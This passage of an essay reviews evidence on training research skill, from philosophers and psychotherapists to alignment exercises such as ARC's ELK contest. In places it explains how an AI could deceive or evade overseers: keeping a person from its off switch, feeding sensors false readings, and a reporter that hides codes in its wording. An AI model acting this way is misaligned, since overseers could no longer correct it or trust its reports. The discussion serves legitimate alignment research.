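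Bach also thinks the comparison with nurses and forecasters is unfair, because direct feedback matters for predicting events, intervening in them or sorting things into fixed categories, whereas philosophers mostly build theories. Philosophers can instead check whether a theory is coherent, simple and able to unify different subjects. But the astrologer from Larrick and Feiler's example could pass a test of coherence. The defence also fits alignment less well than it fits metaphysics, because much conceptual alignment work is ultimately about predicting how future systems will behave.

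His more useful suggestion is that experts can be good at one part of a task and bad at another. In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived. But a statistical formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival, which suggests that they could identify the relevant features but couldn't combine them into an accurate overall rating.

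If mentors are like these doctors, their lists of relevant considerations may be more useful than their overall ratings. The study provides limited support for this because it compared the doctors with a formula, not with novices, and the researchers needed the survival data to determine how to weight each feature.

Bach also cites evidence that people can learn to see the structure of a problem by comparing examples, without any feedback. A student facing a probability problem about oil sales does better to recall a probability problem about soil erosion than an algebra problem about oil. Comparing problems that share a structure makes people more likely to recall the useful one. A mentor could easily set exercises like this, but Bach concedes that seeing a parallel doesn't help if the lesson carried over is false.

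There is better evidence that philosophers are skilled at analysing arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. In another, philosophers did better on simple maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Neither result shows that training was responsible, because people who are good at reasoning may be more likely to choose philosophy. And after a 40-hour course in formal logic, undergraduates were no better at a standard puzzle about testing a rule.

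In *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, De Cruz argues that many philosophical intuitions come from ordinary mental processes that develop early in life, and that philosophers' expertise lies in eliciting them. On this view, Gettier's achievement was to construct the case, and his readers needed no special ability to respond to it. If she is right, training people to produce counterexamples should be easier, because a reader can quickly tell whether a case works on them.

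### Later tests of intuitions

Horvath and Wiegmann looked for an expert advantage across a wider range of biases. In an experiment they described in a 2021 post, they gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each framed in a way they expected to either raise or lower agreement. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Half the participants read that this would result in the swimmers "being saved", and the other half that it would result in the fisherman "being killed".

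Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the individual scenarios, the philosophers showed a clear effect only in a version of the disease problem, while laypeople also showed one in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a real advantage, but "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which biases philosophers would resist.

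Even that may overstate the evidence. They did not correct for testing five scenarios, and they acknowledged in the comments that the shark result would not be significant if they had. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another also doesn't establish that the groups differ.

Comparing professionals with laypeople can't separate the effects of training from differences in who chooses to train. Following students over time is better. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* describes a study by Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel, who compared philosophy undergraduates with other students over three and a half years. The philosophy students' verdicts on some famous cases came to differ from other people's. The researchers attribute this to the students having learned the standard interpretation of those cases,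 rather than a general skill.

This is a problem for anyone planning to train conceptual judgment through a mentor's verdicts. A trainee could learn to agree with the mentor on every case they have discussed without getting better at judging new ones.

None of these studies tested deliberate practice. Philosophy students write essays and discuss cases, but they rarely work through a large set of cases just to improve their verdicts, and no answer key exists for such a set. We can therefore learn from the results about long experience with criticism from colleagues, but not about what a well-designed exercise could do.

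### The argument-mapping seminar

A group of philosophers at Princeton designed an exercise for the skill that philosophers most plausibly have. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a 12-week seminar in which first-year students diagrammed the structure of philosophical arguments, a technique called argument mapping. Each claim goes in a box, with the conclusion at the top. A green bracket marked "because" joins a claim to the reasons for it, and a red bracket marked "however" joins it to objections.

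Students had to decide whether two premises supported a conclusion together or separately. Suppose someone argues that an AI will resist being switched off because it has a goal and because being switched off would stop it achieving that goal. Neither premise supports the conclusion alone, so they belong under one bracket. If either could support it alone, they would need separate brackets. Students also had to add premises that the author left unstated.

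The texts were mostly by philosophers such as Thomson and David Lewis, sometimes adapted. For the first four weeks, students filled in blanks in partly finished maps, then drew their own. They worked in groups of two or three in a weekly three-hour class and then did a problem set, which took about five and a half hours. The instructors aimed for at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 over the term, and used students' ratings of each problem set to adjust the difficulty of the next.

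Students got feedback twice a week. They brought unfinished maps to a session where instructors pointed out problems. The students then revised their maps and handed them in for detailed written comments, often with a model solution. The instructors withheld grades because they thought grades would distract from the comments. This is much closer to Ericsson's description of a music lesson than most university teaching is, but it was expensive because each class of fifteen had three instructors.

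Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The researchers compared them with 56 other Princeton first-years, using the Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The section consists of multiple-choice questions about short arguments, and its passages were very different from those in the seminar. Everyone took one version at the start of term and another 85 days later.

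Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The difference of about 2.1 questions is 0.71 standard deviations of the students' gains. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.04, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Part of the difference probably comes from the groups' different starting scores. Seminar students began 1.5 questions behind, and students tended to improve by about 0.4 of a question more for each question lower they first scored. That accounts for 0.6 of the 2.1-question difference. The remaining 1.5-question advantage is still statistically significant.

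The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays by students in a large introductory philosophy course who had done the same readings. A grader who didn't know who had written the essays or what the study was about scored the seminar essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. But nobody had compared the two groups' writing beforehand. The same grader scored structure, accuracy and understanding, and the three scores agreed so closely that they may reflect a single overall impression.

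The main weakness is that the researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place and couldn't get one, which makes the groups more alike in motivation. But seminar students may still have tried harder on a final test of something they had worked on all term. The comparison group also had no special training in argument, so the study can't separate the effect of drawing maps from the effect of ten hours a week of close reading with good feedback. For a mentor deciding whether to run something similar, the whole program of reading, mapping and feedback matters more than the mapping software.

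Other evidence is mixed. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, report benefits among university students and intelligence analysts, based partly on comparisons with benchmarks from other research. But Cullen and colleagues note that many earlier studies had no control group, and that some recent ones found only slight gains on the LSAT, despite larger gains on a lower-quality critical-thinking test. The Princeton result is therefore unusually good, perhaps because of the harder texts and the amount of feedback. I expect a repeat with random assignment to find a smaller effect.

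### Which skills the seminar reached

| Component skill | What the students practised | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a confusion | Finding gaps in their own understanding of a text | Not measured separately |
| Turning it into a question | Very little, since instructors chose the texts and the task | None |
| Producing counterexamples | Finding unstated premises that a counterexample could attack | Not measured separately |
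| Judging an argument | Working out which claims support which, and how | Higher LSAT scores and better essays |
| Choosing what to work on | Nothing | None |

The seminar could offer accurate feedback because its task was mostly to work out what a text argued. Whether Thomson's argument about abortion succeeds is a conceptual question with no accessible answer, but an instructor can check a student's account of the argument against her text and show them the sentence they misread. Alignment mentors could do the same with arguments about whether AI systems will seek power, and could expect trainees to get better at seeing what those arguments assume.

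Weighing the assumptions is harder. The mapping software lets users thicken a line to show how strongly a reason supports its conclusion, and judging that strength is closer to what a conceptual researcher has to do. An instructor can check a missing premise against the text, but has no similar way to check how thick a line should be.

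## Psychotherapists: adding practice and feedback to a profession that lacks them

Psychotherapists, like philosophers, work mostly through conversation, but their aim is to help clients get better, which researchers can measure. Even so, individual therapists learn little about the effects of their own choices. Since about 2015, some therapists have tried to fix this with deliberate practice, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. The trials are also relevant to why the meta-analysis found such a low figure for professions.

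### Why experience teaches therapists so little

Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, examined Shanteau's claim that psychotherapy is a profession without expertise and judged it reasonable. One reason, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor authors study examining idea that psychotherapy is a field without expertise* (2014), is that therapists lack tangible feedback. A client who recovers might have recovered anyway, and the therapist never sees how the client would have responded to a different remark. Reputation is also a poor guide. James Lichtenberg, one of the researchers, spoke of therapists who are good but whose patients "don't tend to get better".

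*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre for an average of nearly five years each. Their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before every session. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations between the first questionnaire and the last, about as much as in clinical trials. But this improvement shrank with each year of a therapist's experience by a tiny amount, 0.012, or one fewer success per 148 patients. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a German study that mostly found no link between experience and patients' improvement. Neither result suggests that therapists get better with experience on average.

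Goldberg and colleagues also report that 39% of the therapists got better over time. That figure is probably too high, because half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and a trend line through so few results can slope upward by chance. The researchers' main model accounts for this. If therapists' true yearly changes follow a bell curve, the model's estimates imply that only about a quarter improved, and by very little.

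These therapists could see their patients' scores in real time, so they had prompt and fairly reliable feedback, but it wasn't rich. A therapist can't tell from a worsening score which remark in last week's session caused the harm, and nobody required the therapists to rehearse a better one.

Closer supervision may not be enough either. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan in which supervisors reviewed recordings of 45 trainees' sessions. Clients' distress fell as the trainees gained hours of experience, but the benefit was no greater for later clients than for earlier ones. Chow suspects that the trainees learned how to help a particular client without becoming better therapists in general. Some of the benefit may not have come from the trainees' learning, because as their hours added up, their clients were also getting more therapy, an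 average of 60 sessions each.

### One practice session

In deliberate practice, a therapist rehearses a single reply instead of a full hour of therapy. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) used exercises from a published manual in which one person plays the client and another the therapist. In one exercise, the client says in a pessimistic voice that they agreed to this approach but are starting to doubt that it suits them.

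The trainee answers immediately, as they would in a real session. Suppose they explain why the approach usually works. Trainers call the urge to fix a problem by advising or persuading the "righting reflex", and acting on it tends to make clients resist more. The coach compares the reply with written criteria for the skill and points out that the trainee defended the treatment before asking what was wrong. The client repeats the line and the trainee tries again. This time the trainee might thank the client for raising the doubt, put the agenda aside and ask what has and hasn't suited the client, which is roughly the manual's model answer. The trainee then rates how difficult the exercise was, and the group makes the next one harder or easier.

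The task is easy to repeat and the feedback is prompt, but its accuracy depends on the rating criteria. The ratings are a proxy for the final outcome, which is whether clients recover. A trainee can learn to give replies that coaches rate highly and still be unable to do so with an unfamiliar client, and a trainee who does well with unfamiliar clients may still not help them recover.

Improving even a good proxy improves the outcome by a smaller amount. Lagerberg and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.28 between recovery and the working alliance, meaning how well therapist and client agree and get on. If training improved the alliance by half a standard deviation, and the correlation were entirely due to the alliance helping clients recover, recovery would improve by 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14 standard deviations. The real gain is probably smaller, because clients who are already recovering tend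 to rate the alliance more highly.

### Practised skills and new people

Westra, Norouzian and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a Deliberate Practice Workshop for Developing Appropriate Responsivity to Resistance Markers*, randomly assigned 88 therapists to one of two workshops on handling clients who resist change or feel torn about it. Henny Westra taught the same ideas in both two-day workshops, which Norouzian (2023) describes in detail in *Learning to Manage Resistance and Ambivalence*. In the practice version, participants spent a day and a half responding to 5- to 30-second video clips of clients. Several people shared their replies to a clip, Westra explained which parts would calm or provoke the client, and then she gave model replies. The traditional version included some exercises but very little feedback.

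Immediately afterwards, the practice group did better on every skill that observers rated. Four months later, the therapists held 20-minute interviews with strangers who were undecided about a real change in their lives, such as a choice of career. Therapists from the practice group provoked less resistance, and the strangers rated them as more empathic. Skills had declined in both groups, but the practice group remained more skilled.

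This is good evidence that the skill transferred to new people. The therapists didn't know that the workshops differed, so higher expectations are unlikely to explain the result. But Westra did know, and may have taught the practice version with more enthusiasm. The practice group also reported practising more in the following months, which may be part of how the workshop worked. By then both groups were about equally confident, so the therapists in the traditional group seem not to have noticed how much skill they had lost.

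Norouzian used the same data to ask whether practice helps people who start out less skilled. In the traditional group, therapists who responded empathically to resistance before the workshop did better four months later, but in the practice group, starting skill made little difference. If that holds up, a mentor with good exercises would have less need to select talented trainees. But the pattern appeared for only two of three outcomes and one of two measures of empathy.

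*The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice* (Nurse and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine reports of randomised trials, three of them from Westra's trial. The practice group did better than the control group in all nine. *Experienced therapists can give psychology students an extra boost* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a study in which students seemed to become better at talking with patients after observing experienced therapists at work, so hearing expert replies may account for some of the difference.

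Nurse and colleagues also found that few studies gave trainees individual guidance from an expert. Chow, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy*, came closer to Ericsson's definition. They randomly assigned 72 participants either to receive coaching aimed at their own weaknesses or to reflect on their performance without feedback. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the trial, everyone watched eight videos of difficult clients and wrote a reply to each. Only the coached group improved. Their gains carried over to a new client with the same kind of problem and then to a new kind of problem, but not to the client in the final test.

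The trial is weaker than its design suggests, because only 20 of the 39 coached participants and 22 of the other 33 finished. The feedback was also based on the rating scale used to measure the results, so participants may partly have learned how to score well on it. The self-assessments are worrying for anyone who practises alone, because participants' ratings of their own replies were unrelated to the raters' scores, and those who only reflected gave themselves higher ratings than the coached participants gave themselves.

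### Real clients and recovery

The evidence is weaker for effects on actual patients. Lagerberg and colleagues randomly assigned 37 Swedish therapists to an eight-week online course or a waiting list, and asked their patients to rate the alliance before and after. Ratings fell in the practice group and rose in the waiting-list group, a difference just short of statistical significance. With only 64 ratings from after the course, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. An earlier study of seven doctoral students by Clara Hill and colleagues also found no significant improvement in clients' ratings of the alliance, although the students' own ratings of it rose.

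Participants in the Swedish trial got most of their feedback from one another, although the manual calls for a trained supervisor, and this may be one reason for the result. Chow's *Can "Deliberate Practice" Make Things Worse?* classifies courses that follow a manual as purposeful rather than deliberate practice, because they don't start from what the individual learner can already do. By that standard Westra's workshop, where the whole group shared the feedback, wasn't deliberate practice either, so the distinction doesn't justify dismissing the disappointing trial while keeping the successful one.

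Most of the evidence on recovery itself is correlational. Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The role of deliberate practice*, found that among 17 therapists, those who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better results with clients. Lagerberg and colleagues note that this time explained only 0.3% of the variance in outcomes. Any characteristic of therapists would explain little, though, since differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variance at Goldberg's counselling centre. A bigger problem is that a later replication found no relationship.

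The most encouraging result comes from a second study by Goldberg and colleagues, at a Canadian agency that tracked every client's progress and encouraged therapists to practise. Norouzian reports that the study covered 153 therapists and 5,128 clients over seven years. Clients' average improvement grew by 0.035 standard deviations a year, or about 0.25 in total, whereas results at the counselling centre had declined slightly. But the study had no control group, and the agency combined practice with outcome tracking, so we can't tell how much the practice contributed.

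The newest study measured both skill and recovery. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo, Saxon and ten colleagues (2026) gave nine therapists 32 hours of training over ten weeks. According to NIHR ARC East Midlands' *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026), the team had also built a machine-learning model that identified, with about 90% accuracy, sessions unlikely to help the patient. Few clients agreed to let it assess their sessions, partly because they distrusted AI.

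The therapists' rated skills rose by more than two standard deviations. The share of clients who reliably improved rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety. Neither change was statistically significant, and the study had no control group. It was also far too small to determine whether client outcomes improved. A trial would need roughly 4,200 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 58% to 61%, and more if clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results.

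| Study | Ratings of the practised skill | Performance with new people | Clients' recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westra and colleagues | Better than the traditional workshop | Better in interviews four months later | Not measured |
| Chow, Lu and colleagues | Better than reflection alone | Better with most new clients on video | Not measured |
| Lagerberg and colleagues | Not measured | No gain in patients' ratings of the alliance | Not measured |
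| Goldberg and colleagues, agency study | Not measured | Not measured | Slow improvement, no control group |
| Malins and colleagues | Large improvement, no control group | Not measured | Small, non-significant improvement, no control group |

This pattern explains why two recent reviews seem to disagree. Nurse and colleagues mainly compared rated skills and found that practice always did better. *A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) examines whether practice improves the results of therapy. It covers 20 studies, only three of which fit the current definition of deliberate practice, and concludes that the evidence is too preliminary to support or refute the method.

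A larger trial could test the missing step. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a plan to randomly assign 240 trainees to deliberate practice, structured feedback, both, or conventional teaching, then follow the patients they treat.

### What conceptual researchers can copy

The format of the exercises should carry over fairly easily. A mentor could present a short argument about AI systems that contains a hidden assumption, ask for an objection, explain what the objection missed and ask for another attempt. Westra's workshop suggests that one expert can do this with dozens of people at once. To find out whether the exercise had worked, the mentor would need to set unfamiliar arguments some months later and have someone else rate the answers, since the trainees' own sense of progress is very weak evidence.

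The mentor could not copy the check on whether patients recover. Therapy trainers might be wrong about what makes a good reply, but if trainees' ratings rise and their patients do no better, the trainers have a reason to change their criteria. Conceptual researchers rarely get comparable evidence, and even an expert panel's judgments of the trainees' objections would only be another proxy for research skill. A mentor could therefore repeat Westra's trial with alignment researchers, find a large and lasting improvement, and still not know whether the trainees had become better at the research or only at what the mentor rewards.

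## Exercises and contests written for alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have written several sets of exercises for newcomers, and one organisation has paid outsiders for attempts at its main problem. Nobody seems to have tested any of these the way Westra tested her workshop, so there is no direct evidence that they make people better at research. But we can work out who marks each exercise, how soon, and against what standard.

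### Ngo's list

The AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Alignment research exercises* in 2022. Its few dozen problems range from standard facts about machine learning to open research questions, and are meant for people who already know the material of an introductory course. Ngo rated each problem's difficulty from one to three stars, but he hadn't tried to solve them all and warned that the ratings might be far off. He was also unsure which problems were worth doing, so he told readers to keep asking themselves whether each one was useful. Few of the problems have answers, and he invited readers to submit more.

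Some of the items are ordinary textbook problems. In one, 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The task is to find the core, meaning the ways of dividing the money that no group could improve on by trading only among themselves. Everyone together can earn $10,000, and they could still earn that without any one right-shoe owner, so the others will reject any division that gives that person money. Every right-shoe owner therefore gets nothing. A left-shoe owner who got less than $10 could do better by leaving with a right-shoe owner, so each left-shoe owner gets exactly $10. A learner can check this reasoning alone in a few minutes, but the problem is practice in economics and involves no conceptual question.

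In another item, the learner has to predict the result of an old study in which researchers split insects into groups and repeatedly selected the smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. Michael Wade ran an experiment of this kind on flour beetles in the 1970s, and the beetles kept their numbers down partly by eating eggs and larvae. Selection favours anything that keeps a group small, but a learner can easily predict restraint because that is how a person would like the insects to solve the problem. This lesson is useful to anyone who designs a training process for AI, and the learner gets immediate, accurate feedback.

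The item works only once, though, and only on someone who hasn't heard the story. A correct prediction may also be luck. Deliberate practice would take dozens of studies with surprising results, chosen so that the same mistake kept coming up. Ngo also asks whether a particular bias influenced the learner's prediction, and nobody can mark the answer.

Another exercise, which is harder to grade, is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the alignment problem. In this approach, which Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are from the person's behavior. Part of the appeal is that the AI has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it calculates a 70% chance that a plan is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Carrying out the plan regardless is worth 0.7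 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will switch the AI off only if it is bad, letting them decide is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, so the AI does better by letting them decide.

Ngo's answer is an argument from MIRI called the problem of fully updated deference. Deferring is worth 7 only because the person's decision gives the AI information it lacks. Suppose the AI has learned everything it can from the person's behaviour, still puts the chance at 70%, and can predict that the person will switch it off either way. Being switched off is then worth 0 and carrying out the plan is worth 4, so the AI does better by keeping the person away from the switch.

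This argument is hard to follow. The blogger Scott Alexander, who explained it plainly in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), says he struggled with it for a very long time. A commenter on *Alignment research exercises* couldn't see how the argument bore on what an AI trained this way would do, and answered instead that such an AI can learn only what its human overseer can teach it, so the approach solves at most the part of alignment that consists of learning from a teacher.

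The two answers don't conflict, and both may be right. But a learner who gave the reader's answer would see that it didn't match the supplied one and might conclude that they had failed. An answer key for a conceptual question contains another argument, which someone still has to evaluate.

| Kind of item | Example from Ngo's list | What can settle it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook result | Divide the money among the shoe owners | A proof | Minutes |
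| Known outcome | Predict the result of the insect study | The published result | Minutes |
| Something to run | Find the hardest task for which a language model can write a plan and carry out every step | Running the model | Minutes or hours |
| Judging an argument | Decide whether a paper about the power of reward holds up | Another person's judgement | When somebody replies |
| Framing | Think of another type of human feedback, or another measure of how modular a network is | Another person's judgement | When somebody replies |
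| Open research | Enter a contest for an unsolved problem | The organisers' judgement | Weeks, if at all |

Roughly a dozen of the items belong in the first two rows. The items closest to conceptual research are in the last three, where the learner needs a reply from someone else. One reader particularly liked the framing items, which ask for alternatives to the way someone has specified a problem. But a comment in the same discussion described reworking concepts alone as "slow and feedback-impoverished". Ngo recognised this difficulty when someone suggested an open-ended exercise on investigating a network's neurons. He replied that it seemed too hard, because people would struggle to know where to start or how much progress they were making.

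### Proofs and application questions

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, avoided the marking problem by setting mathematics exercises. His sequence *Fixed Points* (2018) contains about 30 of them and examples of research that uses fixed points. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Fixed points come up in the theory of agents because an agent's predictions may affect the world it is predicting, so it needs a prediction that remains correct once made.

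*Topological Fixed Point Exercises*, by Garrabrant and Eisenstat, begins with a row of dots joined by edges. Each dot is blue or green, with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green. The task is to show that an odd number of edges join dots of different colours. As we move from left to right, the colour changes at each such edge. We start on blue and finish on green, so the colour must change an odd number of times.

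The next exercise uses this result to prove that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere. We can divide the interval into short steps and colour the ends of each step blue where the curve is below zero and green elsewhere. By the earlier result, at least one step has a blue end and a green end. As the steps get shorter, we can choose a sequence of these two-coloured steps that closes in on a single point. Arbitrarily close to that point, the curve takes values below zero and values at or above zero, so because it is continuous, it must be zero there.

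A learner can find out within minutes whether such a proof works, without relying on anyone's taste. Each exercise also prepares the learner for the next. The exercises therefore meet most of the six conditions, but transfer is doubtful. Garrabrant said they weren't directly connected to AI safety, although he thought they were good preparation for one branch of alignment theory. The exercises teach people to use a concept that someone else has chosen. A student who finishes them can prove theorems about fixed points, but hasn't practised deciding whether a problem about agents is a problem about fixed points.

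In 2022, Vivek Hebbar wrote a set of problems that requires much more of this kind of decision. The problems were application questions for people who wanted to work with him and Soares in MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with alignment researchers. They were also research questions, and MIRI offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

In one problem, the applicant must describe, ideally in detailed pseudocode (step-by-step instructions close to a program), an AI that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer has unlimited speed and memory, and the goal doesn't involve human values, so the applicant can't blame a lack of computing power or the vagueness of those values. The applicant might start by rewarding the AI whenever its sensors detect diamond, then notice that feeding the sensors false readings would earn the same reward. They must write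 down every such difficulty, then imagine that they ran the program and it failed, and explain how.

Writing pseudocode for an idea is good practice at noticing confusion, because it is hard to do when the idea only sounds clear. But Hebbar's problems served as a test for choosing trainees, and a test can select people well without teaching them anything. An applicant who receives only a rejection doesn't find out which difficulty they missed. To use the same problems for training, a mentor would have to go through each answer and ask for another attempt.

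### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, came closer to providing that kind of repeated correction. In late 2021 it published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), then ran a contest for solutions until February 2022. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the aim as training an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when its model of the world contains the correct answer.

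ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will record. A person watches the predicted video and chooses actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief could cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in place, and the predicted video would look fine. The predictor's internal calculations might still represent the theft, because predicting the video could involve working out that the thief puts up the screen. ARC wanted a way to extract that information.

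An obvious approach is to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A direct translator reports what the predictor's calculations represent, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and nobody can supply the correct answers for those cases. Contestants had to find a training method that would produce the direct translator.

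### One proposal and its counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center's account of the results sorts the entries by the counterexamples that ruled them out, so we can follow one line of thought through several revisions. That line of thought starts from two situations with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The simulator gives the same answers in both, but the translator doesn't, so a training method could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

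The counterexample is a reporter that randomly picks one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video and describes it, using the predictor's internal state only as a source of randomness. Its answers vary as much as the method requires but reveal nothing about the diamond.

A revised method rewards the reporter only when its answers help another AI work out the predictor's internal state. Random answers are much harder to use for this. But the reporter could hide a code in its wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same to a person, but they could signal different things to the other AI. ARC thought such codes were essentially always possible, so it gave proposals with this flaw only an honourable mention.

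Some entrants dealt with this by allowing only short answers, such as yes or no, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC's next counterexample was a reporter that hides its code in facts people can't check. If people can't check the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, and those answers don't constrain one another, the reporter can use them to send any of 2²⁰ (about a million) messages without contradicting itself. Questions about the dark side of the moon are an extreme example. Leaving out irrelevant questions would prevent that, but after someone has tampered with a camera, people can't check many relevant details, including whether the tampering happened.

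It isn't clear that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because defeating them required a new, more pessimistic assumption about the world. In general, an entry could win the contest without solving the problem, as long as it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published.

### Why the rule is fast

ARC rejects a proposal as soon as anyone can describe a possible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. In *AI alignment research links*, Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, gives speed as part of the reason. He worries that alignment theory has no natural feedback loops, so people can easily spend years making "fake progress". Finding out whether a method will work on future AI systems could also take years, but finding one situation in which it would fail may take an afternoon. ARC's researchers could therefore expect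 new proposals and counterexamples every day.

The feedback is also more informative than a bare score. Someone who learns that their reporter's wording could contain a hidden code knows what to fix. Learners can practice both proposing a method and trying to break it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round, which closed in mid-January, drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. Contestants had to wait longer for feedback than ARC's own researchers did. They could email a rough outline and, if ARC had time, receive a short verdict, such as that the idea might qualify but needed to address a particular issue. A full verdict came only when ARC judged the entries.

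By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. About one entry in six won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising idea it hadn't considered, but nobody won that much. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it already knew. The proposals also resembled one another more than ARC had expected.

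The resemblance could mean that newcomers can learn to make the same moves as experienced researchers, or that a detailed problem statement steers everyone in the same few directions. The contest did seem to teach people the problem. One entrant, who wasn't eligible for a prize, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would otherwise have won $15,000. They weren't excited about their own solutions, but felt they now understood the problem well enough to quibble with ARC's report.

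### How accurate the verdicts were

Counterexamples still require judgment, although they look more objective than ratings because anyone can examine them. Somebody has to decide whether a counterexample defeats the proposal and whether it was already on the list. ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough proposals and asked why ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered them.

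Another entrant, who had received an honourable mention, argued that none of the published counterexamples defeated their proposal. One of the organisers replied with an objection, then realised after several exchanges that he had been looking at a different entry by the same person. He agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than proposals that a hidden code could defeat. He then sketched a new counterexample, which he thought would probably work but hadn't yet stated formally.

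This exchange shows that the verdicts were noisy and that an entrant could correct one. Because the organiser had to spell out his objection step by step, the entrant could see that it didn't apply. If ARC had only published scores, the entrant would have had no reasoning to dispute. But the correction took a long conversation with an expert, which ARC could hardly have offered for all 197 proposals.

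Counterexamples can also be wrong. Christiano once rejected a method because of a story in which an AI simulates the world in terms of atoms, then noticed that the story was impossible, since the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. A more complicated version of the story revived the objection to the method. A learner who practises only attacking proposals may not develop the habit of checking their own counterexamples.

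### Whether the standard is right

The rule can also mislead more systematically, because it rejects every method that fails in some imaginable situation, including methods that would work on every AI anyone builds. These mistakes are all wrongful rejections, so more practice won't average them out. A learner could become very good at thinking of exotic failures without learning anything about which failures are likely.

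One critic made a similar point in response to ARC's results. Training data never fully determine what a model learns, so the critic thought a solution would have to exploit the structure of particular models. A method that must work for every possible model can't do that, so the critic concluded that ARC's standard excluded the most promising approaches.

Mark Xu of ARC had explained why the group was keeping the standard. He put the chance of fully solving the problem in the worst case at about a third, and expected to learn more by pursuing that goal until a counterexample showed a fundamental reason it was impossible. This is a reasonable way to run a research project, because proving something impossible is also progress, but it is less clearly a good way to train people, who will later have to choose between imperfect methods.

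Passing the test doesn't mean much on its own either. A proposal survives if nobody has thought of a counterexample, so the result depends on how good the people testing it are at finding one. A mentor working alone would presumably pass many proposals that ARC's staff would have defeated.

### Practising framing

The contest also gave entrants little practice in framing problems, because ARC had already decided what the question was and what would count as an answer. It listed nine features of the difficult situations that a proposal had to handle, such as tampering that no later action could reveal. Entrants practised producing counterexamples and judging arguments within that framework. A proposal could earn a prize for clarifying some aspect of the problem, but ARC described the contest as a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", which is nearly the opposite of learning to frame problems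 independently.

Other researchers disputed the framing. Soares argued in 2022 that existing research plans neglected a hard part of alignment, which is that an AI's abilities may suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. An entrant could win a prize from ARC without considering whether Soares was right.

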